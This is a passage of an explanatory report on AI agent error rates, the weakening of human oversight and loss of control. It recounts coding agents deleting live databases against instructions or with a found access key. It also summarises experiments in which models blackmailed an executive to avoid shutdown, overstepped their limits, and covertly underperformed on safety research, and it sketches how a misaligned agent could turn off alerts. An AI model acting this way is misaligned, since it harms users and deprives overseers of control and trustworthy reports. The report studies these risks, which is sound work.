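The bottom rows can't be taken literally, since hardly any job takes a person one second. The analysis behind the falling-rate curve found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better. Ord still slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 14-minute figure is therefore probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

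### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

The failure rate among agents still running can fall during a task even if no agent becomes safer as it works. A lower failure rate in the second hour than in the first is therefore not enough reason to check the remaining agents less.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the failure rate is constant within each kind. The agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks. It completes 45% of two-hour tasks, rather than the 34% that a single constant failure rate would predict, because nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay. METR's results for GPT-5, which always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others, also suggest that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty.

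Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves can't show whether the failure rate rises during each task, however precisely researchers measure them. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of METR's data that corrected for differences between tasks and found rising rates, although that result depends on assuming that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length.

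To test the effect of task length alone, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. The model attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. It got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in 573 of 800 long runs. In three more experiments, including one with a model from another family, the model also did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for much of the drop.

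If p also falls as n grows for agents at work, p^n overestimates their chance of completing n steps without an error when p comes from short tests. A firm that tested its agent on single bills could overestimate how well the agent would close a month's accounts. However, arithmetic in a prompt is very different from office work, and larger models with tools may do better. Zhao's model also had no software to flag wrong answers.

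### Mistakes that agents repair

The basic formula treats every mistake as final, but agents can repair some of their own, as a coding agent does when it fixes its code after an error message. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five of them. Its effective error rate is then 0.2%, and it completes a 100-step job 82% of the time instead of 37%. Much of the growth in time horizons may come from better repair, since Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much less likely to keep repeating an action that had failed.

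People may still be better than AI systems at correcting earlier mistakes. The people METR timed completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that their ability to correct mistakes may explain the difference. However, the group included people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks even if nobody corrected anything.

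An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. The wrong account number in the supplier file gives the agent no clear feedback if it belongs to a real account and nobody checks the name on it. The payment goes through, and the agent receives the same confirmation as it would for a correct number.

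The mistake must also still be reversible when the agent notices it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings. They recommend that each increase in an agent's authority come with its own independent checks, a limit on how much the agent may do, and a prepared way to undo its changes. An accounts department could do much of this by holding payments for a day before release, so that a mistaken payment could still be cancelled.

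### How many invoice errors get through

A single firm with 400 bills a month would see few irreversible errors. But suppose an accounting company runs the same agent for 500 such firms. At ten actions per bill, the agent takes about 100,000 actions each working day. Suppose also that 0.5% of the actions are wrong, that 0.8% of the wrong ones are irreversible, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. The number of irreversible errors that get through is

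actions × error rate × irreversible share × (1 − reviewed share × catch rate)

The agent makes 500 errors a day, of which four are irreversible. If people review 73% of the actions, about 1.4 of those four go uncaught. If the company cuts review to 40%, the number rises to about 2.6. Over 250 working days, uncaught irreversible errors rise from about 340 to about 640.

The 73% and the 0.8% come from Anthropic's study of tool requests. In that study, 73% was the share of requests with some apparent human involvement, so real reviewers probably look closely at fewer actions than that. The error rate and the catch rate are invented.

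A better model could make up for the reduced review. If the error rate halved to 0.25% while the reviewed share fell to 40%, about 1.3 irreversible errors a day would get through, slightly fewer than at the start. But a company that trusts its agent more will probably also give it more work. Tripling the number of actions would raise the daily number to about 3.8, even at the lower error rate.

All of this assumes that irreversible actions are as likely to be wrong as any others, that reviewers see a random selection, and that errors are independent of one another. A sensible company would choose which actions to review instead of selecting them at random. Only about 800 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible, so if people reviewed all of those and nothing else, just 0.4 irreversible errors a day would get through. Which actions people check can therefore matter more than how many. But dangerous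 actions are difficult to recognise in advance. The company might not review the saving of an account number because it is easy to undo, but the payments that rely on that number are hard to undo.

Errors also tend to come in groups. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's time horizons, call the assumption that an agent's runs are independent "certainly wrong". Zhao reports their finding that all of a model's attempts at a METR task ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format will probably misread it again the next day, and for every client that uses the supplier. The average of 2.6 errors a day could then mean several months with few or no errors, followed by 200 wrong payments in one night. Grouped errors are easier to notice, but they can do more damage before anyone notices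 them, and a reviewer who misses one may miss the rest.

### Two deleted databases

Stein notes that deployed agents have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes this to agents having tools for irreversible actions. The customers in two of the best-known deletions described them publicly.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could run commands on the live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but according to his posts on X, it ran a command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. His instruction was only text in the prompt, so nothing blocked the command. Replit could have prevented the accident by separating the live data from the test version, which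 it began doing automatically afterwards. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

The second accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions. The live database and its recent backups were both on the volume, and the agent erased them within seconds.

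PocketOS could have stored the key more safely, and Railway could have limited what the key allowed or asked for confirmation before such a deletion. PocketOS had to use a backup about three months old until Railway recovered the data. The agent did the damage while trying to repair a fault, so self-repair doesn't always reduce harm.

In both accidents, a single command did the damage, and the agent's permissions determined how much it could destroy. An agent that takes thousands of unchecked actions has more chances to issue such a command than one that takes ten. Both customers got their data back because a copy survived. But a firm that pays the wrong account can't recover the money from a backup. It depends on a bank to stop the transfer in time or on the recipient to return the money.

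## How human oversight weakens

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does and to correct or stop it in time. Many of an agent's mistakes do lasting harm only if nobody catches them early. Firms rarely abolish oversight, but as they give an agent more freedom, they change the supervisor's job from approving each action to watching for exceptions, and then to reviewing the work afterwards. People also tend to supervise an agent less effectively when it seems to be performing well.

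### From approving to reviewing

For the clerk in the firm with the invoice agent, the change might go like this.

| The clerk's role | What the clerk sees | Time to act | What the clerk can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each payment | One proposed payment and its invoice | As long as necessary, because the agent waits | Mistakes in earlier steps that the approval screen doesn't show |
| Watching for exceptions | Payments that the software flags as unusual | Until the payment goes out, which may be seconds | Mistakes that look normal to the software |
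| Reviewing afterwards | A list, sample or summary of completed payments | Too late to prevent a payment, perhaps soon enough to recover the money | Payments outside the sample, and anything the summary omits |

The same person can move between these roles in a single day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. When the work affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each item.

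Supervisors also start to rely on different evidence. Someone who approves a single edit can read it, but someone who delegates a whole programming task may judge the result by automated tests and screenshots. The software engineer Osmani describes this in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* as a shift towards evidence that the agent can produce. The supervisor then depends partly on the agent for information about the agent, like the manager in Setting D who must decide on a higher spending limit.

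### The ironies of automation

Industrial plants had these problems long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers plants where a computer runs the process. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the human operator with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. In practice, the operator has to watch for faults and take over when the machine fails.

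People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

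Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which the automation removes. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves. The operator may also have lost track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than on an ordinary shift.

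Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. The same could happen in an accounts department. A clerk who once processed all 400 bills knows which supplier tends to send the same bill twice, but a successor who joins in Setting C sees only the 60 large payments a month and may never learn this.

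Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most investment in training, which would reduce the savings for a firm that automated to cut labour costs.

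### Complacency and the crash in Tempe

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. A clerk who approves payments between phone calls works under these conditions.

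When an agent becomes more reliable, its supervisor may check it less carefully, and more mistakes can get through even though the agent makes fewer. In a hypothetical case, the invoice agent gets eight of its 400 monthly bills wrong and the clerk catches six, so two mistakes get through. A better agent gets only four wrong, but the clerk has come to trust it and catches one, so three get through. In many cases the better agent would still let fewer mistakes through, but the firm can't assume that it will.

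A test car's safety operator has a similar job to the clerk's but has much less time to react. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, using the car's data, video from a camera facing the operator, and phone records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was supposed to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a video.

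| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards the phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determined that a collision was imminent, then held back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
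| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer away |

Uber's design relied on the operator to see the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to do so.

About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. One had watched the road while the other took notes, but a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs. However, the second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the first to pay attention. Supervisors could have spotted phone use by reviewing the camera videos, but they rarely did.

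The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be too simple, since streaming a video was also a deliberate breach of company policy. Still, Uber's safety plan relied on constant human attention, and the company did not check that operators stayed attentive. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

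### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on certain dates, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after they had begun using it.

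One study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI software arrived (795) with those from the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the software arrived and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

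The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. The drop was steepest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, so part of the drop there could be a return to the average after an unusually good period.

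Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the patients and working conditions may have changed in ways the adjustments did not account for.

A Norwegian trial with a different design found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors did better while using AI, and their results after they stopped did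 not differ significantly from those at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect was temporary, the Polish result may reflect a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. In an earlier experiment that both papers cite, doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software, which supports this interpretation.

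The evidence for lasting skill loss from AI is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. All its doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it can't show what happens to people who learn a job with AI from the first day, which was Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators. The doctors also still did the whole examination, whereas the clerk in Setting C stops processing small bills and so loses much more practice.

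### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve every action can tire and stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, put the share at 97%.

The refusal rate for harmful requests is a better measure of oversight than the overall approval rate, because a perfectly careful user would still approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic measured this refusal rate with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people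 who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It used the results to justify its "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. This check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so most people who start on those plans will never go through a period of approving each action.

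Keeping a tired human as a second check would have added little protection. The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

These results also make the earlier example of an accounting company with 500 clients look optimistic, because it assumed that reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the actions they review. If they caught 13.6%, about 3.6 of the four irreversible errors a day would get through instead of 1.4. Cutting the reviewed share from 73% to 40% would then raise the number only to about 3.8. The company would have lost most of the protection before it cut any reviews, and its records would still show that people had reviewed 73% of the actions.

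### Why a clean record reassures too much

People also relax rules because nothing has gone wrong so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed. Seals had come back damaged from several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more used to the damage and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that they mostly followed the organisation's procedures and did not think they were breaking rules.

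A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can prove about rare failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a system that has run n times without failing could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle missions that had all returned safely, a record compatible with losing about one shuttle in eight. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the fatal crash, and even that many trips without a death would have been compatible with one death in about every 17,000 trips.

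The invoice agent in Setting C makes 340 small payments a month, so it reaches 1,000 in about three months. Even if all of them were correct, the manager couldn't rule out an average of one wrong payment a month. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 correct payments, or more than seven years.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A manager is right to trust an agent more after 1,000 correct payments than after ten. But the calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and that failures are independent. A new model, a new supplier or a higher spending limit makes the old record weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that somebody has checked the payments. In Setting C, a month without recorded errors may mean only that no supplier has complained yet.

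### Intervening when it matters

Supporters of more autonomous agents can accept most of this and still welcome the move away from constant approval. If people approve almost everything by reflex, oversight loses little when they stop. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action.

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. They seem to think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones, although they may reject many plans because of preferences rather than safety concerns. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do. On the most complex work, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of Anthropic's data by the software company Cosmic.

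Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The severity ratings also came from an AI model.

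Uber's operator could also have intervened, with a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road. But being able to stop a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. Having agents ask questions solves only part of this problem, because an agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't ask about it. Automatic checks also have gaps. In Anthropic's tests from March, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company's usage data don't show whether people interrupted when it mattered.

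The reply is therefore convincing where people get a clear signal and enough time to act on it. The firm could arrange both for its invoice agent by alerting the clerk whenever a supplier's bank details change and holding the payment for a day. It could also add a few wrong invoices to the queue each month to measure how many the clerk catches. It should tell the clerk afterwards which ones were planted, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone deliberately makes it fail more often.

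## How people could lose control

If a clerk misses a wrong payment, the firm still controls the invoice agent because it can switch the agent off the next morning. Loss of control is more serious, because people could regain control only by making extreme sacrifices, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

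In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. An invoice agent would be doing this if it kept payments off the clerk's list and copied itself to another company's servers before the firm could switch it off. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer direct the results, even though no system resists them. A firm would be losing control this way if its last accountant had retired and nobody left could judge the agent's decisions or do the work without it. A firm could recover from either kind by bringing in outside experts, which a whole society could not do.

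### Degrees of loss

The European Union's Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly, as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Read literally, this definition covers any agent that ignores an instruction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate such everyday failures from disasters. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. It distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

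| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, which people can easily contain | OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | In a fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow |
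| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which is permanent | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues classify incidents that cause less than about 1.4 billion dollars of damage as deviation rather than loss of control. They took this threshold from a US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS would therefore not qualify as loss of control. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are bounded loss of control and four are strict.

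Money is only a rough guide to these degrees. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, although the two can differ. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers and done nothing else would have caused little damage so far, but it might be very hard to remove.

### Ability, aims and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would be enough, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on the opportunity, which people can limit today. That opportunity depends on where a system works and for what purpose, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. An AI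 system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps to choose targets, even if both use the same model.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, but they doubt that this restraint will last. People will expect larger savings and military advantages from more capable systems, so they will have more reason to give them access. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access that a fault could lead to loss of control. The fault could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so completely solving misalignment would not remove the danger.

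They argue that most paths from that state eventually lead to loss of control, but they give no probabilities. Whether disaster is close to certain depends on how quickly people improve their safeguards. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% every year, society would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a century. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

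### How permissions give a wrong aim its effect

Developers can't fully control which aims a model picks up in training. They may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

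Suppose the invoice agent has similarly learned to aim for an empty list of overdue bills, rather than for paying what the firm owes. In most months both aims lead to the same payments, but they lead to different ones when the clerk holds back a bill because the goods arrived broken.

| What the agent has permission to do | What it could do about the disputed bill |
|---|---|
| Answer questions | Advise the clerk to pay |
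| Draft payments | Put a payment in the clerk's queue with a misleading note |
| Send small payments unasked | Split the bill into two payments below the limit |
| Edit the accounts | Move the due date, so that the bill never counts as overdue |
| Send emails | Ask the bank to raise the limit, in the manager's name |
| Run any code | Turn off the alerts that tell the clerk about unusual payments |

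The agent has the same wrong aim in every row. In the first row, nothing happens unless the clerk takes its advice, and the clerk knows about the broken goods. Each further permission gives the agent another way to act on its aim without persuading anyone. By the last row, it can also interfere with the ways people would find out.

An AI system that can only answer questions can still do harm by misleading people, especially if millions of them consult it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more permissions. But as long as a system can only answer questions, people have to carry out every harmful step, and any of those people might refuse.

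People limit agents through instructions as well as permissions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens when an agent's record of those instructions degrades. Five models, none of them given malicious instructions, worked in ten fields under heavy pressure, on tasks that offered both a legitimate way to finish and a forbidden shortcut. The agents overstepped their limits in 62% of 250 runs when the researchers degraded the record of what they were allowed to do, and in none of another 250 runs when the original limits stayed fully available.

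*The Missing Boundary* calls this loss of control, but Stix and colleagues would class most such cases as deviation. The researchers also designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the 62% can't be applied to ordinary work. The comparison matters more for long jobs, in which an agent such as Codex could lose a spending limit when it condenses its history.

### Why many aims might favour power

The best-known argument for active loss of control doesn't require a system to have a hostile aim. Nick Bostrom set out a version of it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it goes roughly like this:

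1. An agent that plans ahead chooses the actions that best serve its goal.
2. It usually can't achieve the goal if people shut it down or give it a different one.
3. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal.
4. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if it values neither for its own sake.
5. People who try to correct the agent stand in its way, so it also has a reason to deceive or obstruct them.

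The invoice agent can't keep the overdue list empty after the firm switches it off. If it were capable enough to plan for this, it would treat staying on as part of its task.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown ranks first only one time in ten. With 99 other outcomes, shutdown ranks first one time in a hundred.

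The argument also needs to show that people would lose power if AI systems gained it. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that researchers have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize vast power, and have neglected whether this would disempower humanity. A person can gain influence over one thing without everyone else losing control of their lives. It is easier to argue that people would lose control if the systems gain power by disabling the means of correcting them.

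Amodei objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as proof that AI systems will inevitably seek power. The argument assumes that a model always pursues a single narrow goal. The models built so far seem much more complicated, and they pick up humanlike traits and characters from their training text. The calculation with ten outcomes has a similar weakness, because developers don't choose a model's goals at random. They train it to accept shutdown, among other things, and the training may partly work.

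Amodei's own, more moderate version of the argument does not assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. He argues that training is unpredictable and could give a model any of many strange tendencies. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or decide that it is playing a video game and must defeat everyone else to win. Only some of these tendencies would involve a desire for power, but any of them could be dangerous in a model that is highly intelligent, able to act, consistent in its behaviour and poorly controlled by humans.

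This version is harder to refute because it assumes less. It is also less informative, since it gives no reason to expect resistance to shutdown rather than some other bad behaviour, and researchers can't test for every strange tendency a model might have.

### How good is the evidence?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 experimental studies. They considered only active loss of control, in which AI systems seek power, and looked for evidence of eight properties that could make it possible. Some studies counted towards more than one property.

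| Property | Studies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
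| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 6 | Weakly implausible |

Three authors independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. A study that failed on any of these points counted as speculative. Otherwise, it counted as weak evidence for or against the property if most of its ratings were "caution", and as strong evidence if most were "reasonable".

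Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. No study got the top mark for how well its results apply outside the experiment, mainly because the settings were artificial. Researchers can only partly fix this, since they can't responsibly release a dangerous system to see whether it escapes.

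The ratings also depend on how strict the judges are. Under stricter scoring, only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. Under more generous scoring, strategic deception and agency would both become highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also chose influential studies instead of searching systematically, and stopped collecting them in August 2025.

Newer evidence challenges some of the ratings. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for situational awareness weak, partly because a model may remember a published test question without understanding its own situation. Bengio and colleagues, however, reported in February 2026 that models regularly recognise test prompts as tests. The difference may matter little for oversight, because a model that recognises a test for either reason can behave better in it than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also thought that agents could not yet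 work alone for long enough to escape control. Since then, agents have begun to finish software tasks that take a person about a week, although this is still far from evading a determined effort to stop them.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is one of the best-known of the 19 studies. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main version, they told each model to serve American interests. Each model could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. From the messages, it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair.

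In this scenario, the company had adopted a new strategy that conflicted with the model's goal, and the replacement model would support the new strategy. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Typically, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown.

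In further versions of the experiment, no model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, but many did when there was only the threat. In a separate scenario, a conflict over goals alone was enough for models to leak secret designs to a competitor. Explicit orders not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. By contrast, the agents in *The Missing Boundary* always obeyed their orders, perhaps because they had a legitimate way to finish their task, while the email agents had few other ways to avoid replacement.

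That lack of alternatives is also the main objection to the experiment. The scenario puts the threat, the secret and the means of using it together, which would be rare in a real inbox. Uuk and colleagues add that the models may have been solving the problem in front of them rather than trying to survive, since some reasoned about what was good for the company. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would blackmail anyone at work, but the models' safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail in the experiment.

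The models might also have been playing along with an obvious test. To examine this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was a test. If its written reasoning reflects how it decided, suspecting a test made it less likely to blackmail him.

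According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in this evaluation. Training may have removed the behaviour. But newer models may also recognise the scenario, because people have discussed it widely, and Claude Opus 4 already behaved far better when it suspected a test. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the same results on an unfamiliar test would be.

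### Quietly worse work

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that its staff noticed in their own research that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when it worked on AI safety. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the company presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

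The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks and was not an attempt to gain power. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did worse work without telling anyone, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

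AI companies increasingly use agents to research AI safety, so agents that secretly do poor work could delay the methods people need to control later systems. A researcher might give up on an approach that seemed to fail, without knowing that the agent never properly tried it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations in early 2026, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to shut them down.

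### How people might hand control over

Passive loss of control needs no deception or blackmail, and each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked. Stix and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues both leave it out, so their ratings and scenarios don't bear on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument for it:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
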